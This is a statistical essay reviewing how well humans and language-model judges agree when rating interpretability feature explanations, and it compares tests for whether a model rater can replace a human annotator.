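Researchers should plan for more than this, because the kappa in their sample may be lower than they expect. ATLAS.ti gives similar guidance for alpha, based on Krippendorff's tables. For two coders and four equally common categories, it recommends at least 81 coded items if the minimum acceptable alpha is 0.667 and 139 if it is 0.800.

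If the texts are grouped by feature, adding features usually improves the precision of the kappa estimate more than adding texts for the same features. With 150 ratings per person, for example, one text for each of 150 features will generally give a better estimate than six texts for each of 25.

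## How much agreement have studies of feature explanations found?

Human studies of feature explanations are few and small. Bills and colleagues ran an early one as part of their 2023 work, in which contractors tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently when the scores were further apart. The models that wrote and scored those explanations are long out of date. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 are closer to current practice, but none had people rate more than 81 features. They also gave their raters quite different tasks, which affects the results at least as much as the choice of statistic.

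### Yes-or-no fit judgments

Lasy and colleagues had two people judge independently whether 150 texts matched the explanations of 25 expert sub-networks. The model rater, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged the same texts.

| | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0.807 | 0.857 |
| Kappa | 0.487 | 0.602 |
| Standard deviation of kappa over resamples | 0.165 | 0.150 |
| Implied chance agreement | 0.62 | 0.64 |

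The last row isn't in their paper, but it follows from the first two. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

$$A_e = \frac{A_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

which for the two people is (0.807 − 0.487) / (1 − 0.487) = 0.62. If both people used the labels at the same rate, they gave one label to about a quarter of the texts and the other label to the rest. The rarer label was presumably "yes", because only 15 of every 100 texts in the study's main test were activating ones. In that case, when one person accepted a text, the other accepted it only about six times in ten. For a person and the model, the figure is about seven in ten.

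Chance agreement is nearly the same in both columns, so the model's higher kappa doesn't come from a difference in label frequencies. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. If mistakes are independent, the error rate is about 11 percent for each person and about 4 percent for the model.

However, there is too little data to establish that. The two kappas differ by 0.115. If the estimates were independent, the standard deviation of that difference would be about 0.22, nearly twice the difference itself. They aren't independent, because they share the same texts and people, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. Resampling the difference directly would measure it, but Lasy and colleagues report only the two separate spreads. They note that the difference isn't statistically significant, yet also describe the model as "at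 least as consistent a judge as a human rater". A non-significant difference can't support that claim, which needs a test designed for it.

The texts are grouped by explanation, which probably adds to the spread. The reported standard deviation of the percentage agreement between the two people is 0.070, about what would be expected from 32 independent texts.

The explanations may account for much of the disagreement. For example, one expert at the layer used in the human study has an explanation with four unrelated parts: injuries such as bruises, technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. A rater has to check every text against all four. The part about technical writing includes code, legal citations and punctuation, so a lenient rater could accept many texts.

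*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher agreement in a study of 30 features. Three paid annotators each looked at texts that activate a feature, wrote their own explanation, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. GPT-5-mini did the same prediction task using an explanation that a language model had written.

| | Predictions that matched the model's, out of 450 | Pearson correlation between feature scores |
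|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 440 (97.8%) | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 435 (96.7%) | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 439 (97.6%) | 0.86 |

The people and the model were therefore not reading the same explanation. A match means that two separate attempts to understand a feature led to the same prediction, which is in one way harder to achieve than agreement on how to apply a single explanation. But the texts made matching easier. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the feature activates on words for round or circular shapes. Five of the 15 texts mention such shapes, and most of the others have nothing to do with them. The only ambiguous text is about "the eleventh round" of a racing series. An annotator who had explained the feature as "the word round" would accept it, but one who had written "round shapes" would not.

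Jin and colleagues don't report kappa. If a third of the texts were activating, as in their example, and the people and the model each labeled a third as activating, chance agreement would be 0.56 and kappa 0.94. If each labeled only a tenth as activating, kappa would still be high, at about 0.85.

People must have made many of the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini. The model's predictions were right about 92 percent of the time for the two types of dictionary that supplied the 30 features. If it did equally well on these 30, it was wrong on about 8 percent of the texts, but people gave a different answer on only 2.7 percent. So even if the people were right every time they differed from the model, they made about two-thirds of its mistakes too. Some activations are probably impossible for either people or models to predict from the examples.

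The correlations between feature scores are less stable than the match rates. Annotator 3 had one more mismatch than annotator 1 but a clearly higher correlation. With 30 features, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from roughly 0.52 to 0.87, which includes all three correlations.

### Finding the text that doesn't belong

Raters may disagree about an explanation because the explanation is poor or because the feature has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ruled out the first cause in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by not using explanations. Their raters see five short texts with some tokens marked. Four activate the feature, all at a similar strength, and the rater has to pick the one that doesn't. A feature's score is the share of these puzzles that the rater solves, and guessing would solve 20 percent.

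Across 56 features from a small language model, human accuracy averaged 65 percent. It was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on puzzles for the same features ranked them similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, but were mostly lower than the human scores, so they underestimate how understandable the features are.

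On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These correlations are uncertain because each person saw only three to five puzzles per feature. If someone would solve 65 percent of a feature's puzzles in the long run, their score after four puzzles has a standard error of 24 percentage points. Two sets of such noisy scores would rarely have a correlation as high as 0.87 unless both people saw the same puzzles and so found the same ones easy.

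The raters were also the researchers, who had seen many features before. Still, the result suggests that people can agree well about what a feature responds to without putting it into words. Some of the disagreement in other studies may therefore come from vague or overloaded explanations.

### Quality ratings

Paulo and colleagues compared human grades for 81 explanations with five automated scores. The human grades covered 700 texts, or about nine per explanation. The automated scores were fuzzing, simulation, detection, and two that need less compute, surprisal and embedding scoring. Surprisal scoring checks whether an explanation helps a language model predict the words of activating texts. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and the texts into lists of numbers, then checks whether the explanation is more similar to the activating texts than to the others.

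| Automated score | Spearman correlation with human grades | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.53 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

The intervals, calculated here from the sample size, show that the exact order is uncertain. On a larger set of 800 explanations, fuzzing and detection scores correlated at 0.73. If the correlation was the same for these 81, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference between 0.69 and 0.59. The difference between fuzzing and embedding is too large to be due to chance. The human scale may also have favored fuzzing, because its top grade is for an explanation that "describes the activation of the tokens", which is close to what fuzzing measures.

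The correlation between surprisal and embedding scores was 0.79, higher than any score's correlation with the human grades. A researcher with only these two scores might have taken their agreement as a sign that both were accurate.

Paulo and colleagues don't report how well the human graders agreed, so readers can't tell how close fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 is to the noise ceiling. If the averaged human grades had a reliability of 0.60, the ceiling would be 0.77 and fuzzing's corrected correlation would be 0.89. With a reliability of 0.90, the ceiling would be 0.95 and the corrected correlation would be 0.73.

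Liu and colleagues report agreement between two of the paper's authors, who graded 40 explanations of the connection between a feature's inputs and outputs. Their grades had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84 and were within one point of each other for 37 of the 40 features. When a grade of 4 or higher counted as a pass, the two agreed on pass or fail for 37 features, with a kappa of 0.826.

The automated score, a grade from the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with each researcher almost as well as the two researchers agreed with each other. Its Spearman correlations with their grades were 0.809 and 0.777, compared with 0.865 between the researchers. It gave the same pass decision as one researcher on 38 features and as the other on 37.

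The same two people agreed much less when they classified the connection as "Equivalent" (the output expressed the same concept as the input), "Shift" (the concepts differed but had an identifiable link) or "Break" (there was no coherent link). They chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.576. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.29. With three labels, chance agreement can fall below one third only if the raters use the labels at different rates, so the two researchers must have had somewhat different standards for at least some of the labels. Scott's pi, which isn't raised by such differences, would be 0.55 at most.

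*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. One circuit calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Language models ran experiments on small artificial networks and explained what each component did. The researchers knew the right answers because the networks implement short programs.

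Two computer science graduate students graded the explanations without knowing which model had written them. They had the correct answers in front of them, along with detailed instructions and an example for each grade. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same explanations by the same rubrics. The raters applied three criteria:

- **Role:** whether the description of a component matches the correct one, on a three-point scale.
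- **Task:** whether the description of the whole circuit's task is right or wrong.
- **Experiment:** whether a planned experiment would really test the model's hypothesis, on a three-point scale.

The study used two overlapping sets of explanations, the first from two models and the second from four. The table gives the kappas, which are linearly weighted for the three-point scales.

| | Role | Task | Experiment |
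|---|---|---|---|
| **First set:** number of ratings | 110 | 62 | 110 |
| Two people | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Lower human grade and lower model grade | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| **Second set:** number of ratings | 68 | 40 | 68 |
| Two people | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Lower human grade and lower model grade | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| One person and one model | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.74 | 0.23 to 0.59 |

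The 0.96 in the first set corresponds to a single mismatch in 62 labels. (The 0.96 in the second set can't be exact. With 40 yes-or-no labels, one mismatch gives a kappa of at most 0.95, and no mismatches give 1.)

The human–model kappas of 0.75, 0.86 and 0.48 best support the model judges, but each compares two combined grades. Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two human grades and the lower of the two model grades to avoid giving credit for wrong claims. Comparing one person with one model is a fairer match for comparing two people. On that basis, agreement on roles was lower between a person and a model than between two people, with average kappas of 0.72 and 0.83, and agreement on tasks was clearly lower.

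For the planned experiments, the model graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This is weak support for using model graders, since agreement between two people was only 0.37 to 0.46, and Khan and colleagues decided not to use this criterion as an official measure. Yet the four explaining models ranked in the same order by average human grade and by average model grade, with GPT-5.4 first, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen-3-Coder. The human averages came from 17 components and the model averages from the full benchmark. Raters can disagree about many individual plans and still agree on which system plans best, if the differences between systems are large enough.

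### Agreement between model judges

Comparing two models is far cheaper than recruiting people, and several studies compared models to check that their results didn't depend on one judge. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol to grade the final explanations for 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already graded. The two models made the same pass-or-fail decision on 80.4 percent of the explanations that connect input and output.

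This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at least 200 of the 250 features had passed with DeepSeek. A second judge that passed everything would also have agreed with DeepSeek at least 80 percent of the time. If both models passed 80 percent of the features, kappa would be about 0.39. Given DeepSeek's pass rate and the observed agreement, kappa can't be above about 0.55, even if GPT-5.6-Sol was much stricter.

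The way the explanations were produced probably increased the disagreement. The system kept revising each explanation until DeepSeek passed it or the rounds ran out, so some explanations will have passed because DeepSeek happened to grade them too leniently. There is no reason to expect a second judge to be lenient on the same ones.

The models agreed better on another of the study's scores, where a judge only marks which words fit a description of the feature's effect and measured changes in the network's output determine the rest. Their pass decisions matched 87.1 percent of the time, and the Spearman correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the connection between input and output.

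Jin and colleagues repeated all their scoring with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The correlations between the two models' feature scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 for five types of dictionary, and both models ranked the five types in the same order. However, the top two types differed by only 0.003 with GPT-5-mini and 0.006 with GPT-5. When the researchers trained dictionaries five times with different random seeds, those two types averaged 0.9309 and 0.9311 and their order was reversed, so a new training run could change the ranking that both models produced. The two models are also closely related, so their agreement is less informative than agreement between models from different companies.

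Paulo and Belrose compared five models with each other and with people on the puzzles about 56 features. The Pearson correlations between the four larger models ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, while those between each of these models and the human scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.84. The models may share tendencies that people don't have, or the gap may come from the much larger random error in the human scores, since people attempted only 10 to 20 puzzles per feature and each model attempted 100. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved only 27 percent of the puzzles, and its correlations with the other models and the human scores were between 0.58 and 0.65. Including a weak model can therefore lower the measured agreement even when the judges don't really disagree about the features.

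A judge's strictness can also depend on whose work it grades. In the study by Khan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 accepted 73 percent of its own descriptions of the tasks, while Gemini accepted 67 percent of them. Gemini accepted 90 percent of its own descriptions, and GPT-5.4 accepted 85 percent of Gemini's. With 84 tasks, each gap is only four or five descriptions, and both judges ranked the four systems in the same order. On the descriptions of components, Gemini was more generous than GPT-5.4 to three of the four systems, including GPT-5.4 itself.

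### The results side by side

| Study | Task | People | Items | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasy and colleagues | Fit judgments | 2 | 150 texts for 25 explanations | 81%, kappa 0.49 | 86%, kappa 0.60 |
| Jin and colleagues | Predictions from the rater's own explanation | 3 | 450 predictions each, 30 features | Not reported | 97%, Pearson 0.74 |
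| Paulo and Belrose | Finding the text that doesn't belong | The authors | 56 features, of which two people compared 40 | Correlation 0.87 | Spearman 0.85 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Quality ratings, 1 to 4 | Not reported | 81 explanations, 700 texts | Not reported | Spearman 0.32 to 0.69 |
| Liu and colleagues | Quality ratings, 1 to 5 | 2 authors | 40 features | Weighted kappa 0.84, pass kappa 0.83 | Spearman 0.81 and 0.78, pass agreement 95% and 92.5% |
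| Liu and colleagues | Type of connection, three labels | 2 authors | 40 features | 70%, kappa 0.58 | Not reported |
| Khan and colleagues | Grading against a correct answer | 2 students | 110 roles, 62 tasks | Kappa 0.80 and 0.96 | Kappa 0.75 and 0.86 |
| Khan and colleagues | Grading planned experiments | 2 students | 110 plans | Kappa 0.46 | Kappa 0.48 |

Comparing rows is a poor way to learn what causes agreement because they differ in so many ways. Comparisons within a study are more useful because the raters, and usually the items, stay the same. In one study, two researchers agreed on 92.5 percent of pass decisions but only 70 percent of the labels for the same features. In another, two students had a kappa of 0.96 on one question and 0.46 on another. In both studies, agreement was high when the raters had a correct answer or a simple threshold to apply, and low when they had to decide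 the boundaries between categories themselves. Clearer definitions and worked examples for borderline cases would probably help, although the students still disagreed about planned experiments despite detailed instructions.

The explanations and texts probably also affect agreement. Jin and colleagues limited explanations to 30 words and tested them mostly on unrelated texts, while Lasy and colleagues had people check texts against long lists of unrelated patterns. These differences could help explain the gap between 97 and 81 percent, but the studies also differ in their raters and in whether people read someone else's explanation or wrote their own.

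The choice of features especially affects correlations. The 40 features that people graded for Liu and colleagues covered low, middle and high scores, while most of the 250 features used to compare the two models had already passed. So although DeepSeek's correlation was higher with each person (about 0.8) than with the other model (0.65), this doesn't show that it judges more like a person than like another model.

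### What small samples leave unknown

Liu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.826, based on agreement on 37 of 40 features (92.5 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for that agreement runs from about 80 to 97 percent. If chance agreement stays at the 0.57 implied by the reported figures, this corresponds to kappas from 0.54 to 0.94. The result is therefore compatible with two raters who would often disagree on new features. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points on either side would take about 300 features.

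A study with two raters has only one pair to compare, so it can't show how much human agreement depends on the particular people, even if they score more features. Where studies report separate figures for each person, the differences are sometimes large. In the study by Paulo and Belrose, Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with another. GPT-5.4's kappa for planned experiments was 0.23 with one student and 0.43 with the other. A study with only one of these people could have reached a noticeably different conclusion about the model. A panel of five would provide ten pairs, enough to see whether one person scores differently from the rest.

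The raters' backgrounds are another reason for doubt. In at least two of the studies, the raters were the authors themselves, who know what a good explanation is supposed to look like and may have discussed difficult cases for months. Blinding, which Liu and colleagues used, prevents raters from copying each other or the model, but it doesn't remove habits they already share. None of the six studies reports how well its authors agree with outsiders on the same explanations.

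## How can one test whether a model may replace a human rater?

Researchers usually justify a model rater with the informal rule that a model is good enough if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. This is more sensible than a fixed cutoff because the standard is what people achieve on the same task. But "about as well" often means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is the usual result in a small study.

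If researchers treat a non-significant difference between human-human and human-model agreement as a pass, a poor model is more likely to pass when they collect less data. Suppose that, in the long run, two people would agree on 85 percent of texts, but a person and the model would agree on only 75 percent. A standard test would detect this gap about one time in five with 40 texts per comparison, and about 19 times in 20 with 400.

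Some papers don't compare human raters with each other. *C²R* describes the high match rate between its annotators and GPT-5-mini as "confirming its suitability as a proxy evaluator", but without a match rate between the annotators, readers can't tell whether another person would have matched them more often than the model did.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

Before collecting data for a non-inferiority test, researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of agreement they will accept. They assume that the model is worse than a person by at least that much, and accept the model only if the data rule this out. An equivalence test must also rule out that the model is better by more than the margin.

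The table shows four invented studies with a margin of 0.05. It gives 90 percent confidence intervals for the model's agreement with people minus people's agreement with each other.

| Interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 to 0.05 | No significant difference | Fails | Fails |
| −0.04 to −0.01 | Model significantly worse | Passes | Passes |
| −0.02 to 0.03 | No significant difference | Passes | Passes |
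| 0.06 to 0.14 | Model significantly better | Passes | Fails |

The first study is too small to support any conclusion. In the second, the model is almost certainly worse than a human rater, but by less than the researchers had agreed to accept.

Lasy and colleagues' comparison resembles the first row. If their two kappas were independent estimates, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.25 to 0.48. The data would therefore show non-inferiority only with a margin above 0.25, about half the kappa between two people.

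### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a procedure for three or more people who label the same texts. They leave out one person, then calculate for each text the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model and the share who gave the same label as the left-out person. The model or person with the higher share wins the text, and a tie counts as a win for both.

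If all three people reject the film buff text when judging it against the narrow buffer explanation, but the model accepts it, the left-out person wins. With three people and yes-or-no labels, the model and the left-out person tie on a text unless they disagree and the other two people agree with each other.

Let $\rho_f$ be the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the left-out person, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. With a margin of $\varepsilon$, the test tries to reject the hypothesis that

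$$\rho_f \le \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

For example, suppose the model wins 12 texts out of 100, the person wins 8, and the other 80 are ties. Then $\rho_f$ is 0.92 and $\rho_h$ is 0.88. With no margin, a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the data don't show that the model is better. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value falls to about 0.001, which is enough to show that the model isn't worse by 10 percentage points or more.

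Calderon and colleagues repeat this test for each person. Each test is another chance for the model to win by luck, so they apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which makes the threshold for each p-value stricter. With three people, the model wins against at least two only if the second-smallest p-value is at most 0.018 or all three are at most 0.027. P-values of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.20 would give two wins without the correction but only one with it. The winning rate is the share of people against whom the model wins, and the model passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

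Calderon and colleagues let a model fall further short of an expert than of a crowdworker, because replacing an expert saves more money. They suggest margins of 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. With a margin of 0.2 and enough texts, a model can "win" against an expert who did better than it on 25 of every 100 texts and worse on 10. The margin largely decided the results in their experiments. The four models passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one with margins below 0.05.

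They recommend 50 to 100 items and at least three people. The calculation also works with two people, but then "everyone else" is one person, and the result depends on that person's habits.

Lopsided labels are a more serious problem. Suppose the two remaining people reject 95 of 100 texts and accept the other five, and the model rejects all 100 without reading them. The left-out person beats the model on four of the five accepted texts, but wrongly accepts two others and loses those. The person is ahead by only two percentage points, so the model wins when the test allows it a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.001). Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each text by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. The five accepted texts together then count as much as the 95 rejected ones, the person is ahead by 39 percentage points, and the model loses. Feature studies with few activating texts should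 use this weighting.

Interpretability researchers have begun to use the test. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which divides a model's activations into regions, used it to check whether a model could replace human annotators on 58 items of one kind and 29 of another. On one task the model gave the same labels as every person, with a winning rate of 1, and the paper calls it "statistically indistinguishable" from the annotators. That claim is too strong, because a non-inferiority test doesn't test for equivalence, and even a perfect match on 29 items is compatible with disagreement on up to 10 percent of new ones.

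Testing many models also raises the chance that one passes by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and grading criterion on students' answers in economics and medicine. Of these, 42 percent passed, but at least one passed for 90 of the 103 criteria. If each of the roughly 56 combinations per criterion had an independent 5 percent chance of passing wrongly, at least one would do so 94 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt on one set of items and test that choice on another.

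The test also needs many labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, so the individual tests had too little statistical power for the winning rate to be informative. The paper instead reported $\rho_f$ averaged over people, which is a useful description but doesn't by itself justify replacing human raters.

### Swapping a model into a human panel

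The AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids this problem by ignoring who gave each label. It requires at least three human labels per item, but they can come from different people each time. The procedure repeats these steps several hundred times:

1. Draw items at random with replacement, as many as there are in the data.
2. For each item, draw $k$ of its human labels, usually three.
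3. Make a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the human labels.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.

Both panels contain the same items, so an unusually hard sample affects both. The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times \frac{3}{k} \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

The factor $3/k$ is 1 for panels of three and shrinks the margin for larger panels, where replacing one label has less effect. The model passes if $\alpha_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha_{\text{human}} + \varepsilon$ is positive in at least 95 percent of the resamples.

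If the human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the researchers must show that the mixed panel's alpha is above 0.56. An observed 0.57 would rarely be enough, because the result must hold up across the resamples. Each resample has its own margin, as in these three invented ones:

| Human alpha | Mixed alpha | Margin | Mixed − human + margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
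| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.045 | −0.005 |
| 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.036 | 0.056 |

With 300 resamples, the model passes if roughly 15 or fewer look like the second row.

A floor of 0.56 is more lenient than it sounds, because one of the three pairs in a mixed panel of three is still two people. If the model gives yes labels as often as people do, the panel's alpha is one-third of the agreement between people plus two-thirds of the agreement between a person and the model. An alpha of 0.56 then corresponds to a human–model agreement of 0.54. For balanced yes-or-no labels with independent errors, that means people are wrong on 11 percent of the texts and the model on 15 percent. The default margin therefore accepts a model that makes about a third more mistakes than a person, if there are enough data to show that it isn't worse than that.

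### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated labels, where they knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. With four possible labels, more accurate models passed 88 percent of the time with 100 items, 94 percent with 150 and 98 percent with 200. Less accurate models passed less than 5 percent of the time. With only two labels, as in fit judgments, more accurate models passed less often, 82 percent of the time with 200 items.

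They then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. When each model used its best prompting technique, the number of passes rose to 95, although part of the increase may come from having several attempts at the same test. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model raised the panel's agreement, as one would expect if it made fewer mistakes than a typical person.

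Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on ratings of loneliness, even though people agreed very well on those (alpha of 0.90). GPT-5.6 Luna, the model rater in Lasy and colleagues' study, passed on 9 of 17 datasets with its best prompts. A good record on other tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge feature explanations.

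Omar and colleagues could check the test's results on one image dataset because it had known correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a useless model can pass when people barely agree. Random labels have zero agreement with people, so they lower the alpha of a panel of three by about two-thirds. If the human alpha is 0.03, it falls by 0.02, well within the margin of 0.097. The drop exceeds the margin only when the human alpha is above about 0.13. In the simulations, a random rater passed in 62 to 92 percent of runs when the human alpha was below 0.05, in 6 to 12 percent when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and never when it was higher. Omar and colleagues therefore set a minimum human agreement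 of 0.2. Below that level, researchers should first work on the instructions or the explanations.

Whether a model passes can also depend on the choice of test. On nine datasets that allowed both, the AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset of ironic remarks, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Researchers should choose the test and the margin before they see any results.

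### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalence test called the Statistical Turing Test. The test replaces one person at a time with the model, recalculates Krippendorff's alpha each time, and checks whether the average of these alphas is within a set margin above or below the original. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who labelled the same items. The test therefore needs at least four people, and the paper recommends at least 80 items.

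They tried it with GPT-4o mini on two datasets:

| | Film ratings | Truthfulness of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model swapped in | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels swapped in | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for the model | Passes (p = 0.004) | Fails (p = 0.155) |

The model failed the equivalence test on the political statements, even though the two alphas were almost the same, because the estimates varied too much to rule out a larger difference. This is the correct result for an equivalence test when the data are weak.

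The margin is harder to defend. Two groups of people may have similar alphas by chance, which makes the margin too small for any model to pass, or different alphas by chance, which makes it too generous. For the political statements, the margin was 0.034 and its standard deviation over repeated runs was 0.030. Replacing one person with random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, because one rater has little effect on a panel of 43. That drop is well within the margin, so random labels would have passed with more data and the same margin.

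Another problem is that the formula for the p-values treats the number of resamples as the sample size, although a computer can produce any number of resamples from the same labels. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as He and colleagues ran more resamples.

Even a well-made equivalence test would suit few studies of explanations, because it rejects a model for being more consistent than people. When Omar and colleagues added an equivalence requirement to the AltRA-Test and kept the same margin, the pass rate for better models fell from 98 to 3 percent. An equivalence test is appropriate if researchers want the model to reproduce human variation, for example to predict how differently people will read an explanation. If they only want to know whether a text fits, a non-inferiority test is enough.

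### How many people a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, express a model's quality as a number of people, which is more informative than a pass or fail. They score the model against one person at a time and average the results, then do the same for the combined labels of one person, two people, three people and so on. The model's rater equivalence is the number of people whose combined labels score as well as the model. In their example it is 1.96, because the model scores higher than one person and slightly lower than two.

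Suppose each person is wrong on 11.3 percent of balanced yes-or-no texts, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.6, and all errors are independent. The following match rates are with one further person:

| Panel | Texts on which it matches another person |
|---|---|
| One person | 80% |
| Majority of three | 86% |
| Majority of five | 88% |
| A rater who is never wrong | 89% |

A model that matches people on 86 percent of the texts is then worth three people. Lasy and colleagues report match rates of 81 percent between people and 86 percent with the model, which would make their model worth a little under three people. But the curve flattens so quickly that this estimate is very imprecise with 150 texts. The 95 percent interval around the 86 percent runs from about 80 to 91 percent, so the model could be worth one person or more than any number of people.

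The result also depends on how the researchers combine the panel's labels, because a poor method makes the panel look worse and so favors the model. Resnick and colleagues therefore provide a way to estimate the probability of the next person's label from the labels so far. They score against individuals because a majority vote hides how clear each case was. Rejecting a text that nine people in ten would accept is usually a worse mistake than rejecting one that people disagree about.

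### A study of feature explanations that could use these tests

Most human studies of feature explanations have too few raters to test whether a model may replace one. Lasy and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues each had two raters. The AltRA-Test and the Statistical Turing Test need more than two, and the Alternative Annotator Test is unreliable with two. Labelling more texts wouldn't solve this, because the studies would still lack a third person's labels.

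If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that tests whether the model matches the expert as well as recruited non-experts do. This would suit papers whose authors rate their own explanations, but a pass would mean only that the model could replace a non-expert in imitating that one author.

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists independently judged whether each of 723 candidate features was valid, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. The study compared this consensus with the judgments of a model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking. The model accepted 286 features and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. These counts give a kappa of 0.31, mostly because the model accepted too many features. The comparison doesn't show whether the model could replace one psychologist, since a single psychologist would also have disagreed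 with the consensus on some features. The psychologists' labels from before the discussion would be enough to test that.

A new study of fit judgments could use the AltRA-Test. How many texts it needs depends mainly on how much better the model is than people. The figures below are approximate and assume three labels per text, balanced texts, independent errors and a human alpha of 0.60. Under these assumptions, each person is wrong on about 11 percent of the texts.

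| Model's error rate | Texts needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 4% | 90 |
| 8% | 280 |
| 11%, the same as people | 1,100 |

A model that is only as good as a person will usually fail the test in a study with 200 texts. The high pass rates in Omar and colleagues' simulations are for models that are better than people. Failing therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than a person. Researchers who expect the two to be about equal should plan for a large sample or justify a wider margin in advance.

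A reasonable design has 300 features, with one text per feature and three people labeling each text. This requires 900 labels, or 15 hours of work at one label a minute. Using each feature once keeps the items independent, which the test assumes. If the researchers use several texts per feature, they should resample whole features. Half the texts should activate the feature, and the rest should include some that activate similar features. The raters should come from a pool of at least six people, most of them not authors of the study, and should work without seeing each other's labels or the model's.

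Before collecting these labels, the researchers should choose the model and the prompt using other features, and write down the test, the margin and the minimum human alpha. They should publish every label and report the human alpha next to the result. If they plan to compare two dictionaries, they should collect enough texts to run the test on each separately, because a model can pass on the combined data even if it scores one of them too leniently. Omar and colleagues found a similar problem with demographic groups. Four models passed with labels from everyone, but only one of them passed in all 13 groups.

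The test needs only small changes for quality ratings. The items are explanations instead of texts, and researchers calculate alpha with ordinal distances. In either case, they can keep the human labels and test later models on them without recruiting more raters, as long as nobody has used those labels to tune the prompts.

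## Can raters agree and all be wrong?

Replacement tests compare raters with other raters, so a model can pass one by repeating people's mistakes. People can also agree because they share a mistake. To find out whether raters are right, researchers need something to check them against, such as measured activations or items with known answers.

### Why shared mistakes raise kappa

Suppose two raters label 100 texts, half of which fit their explanations. Each rater mislabels ten texts, five that fit and five that don't. Kappa then depends on how many texts they both mislabel.

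| | Independent mistakes | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 85 | 90 |
| Only one right | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| **Accuracy of each rater** | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Kappa** | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Error rate inferred from kappa** | 10% | 5.3% | 0% |

In the last column, both raters make the same mistake on 10 percent of the texts. Kappa is perfect, but neither rater is more accurate than in the first column. The inferred error rates come from the earlier formula, which assumes the raters make mistakes independently.

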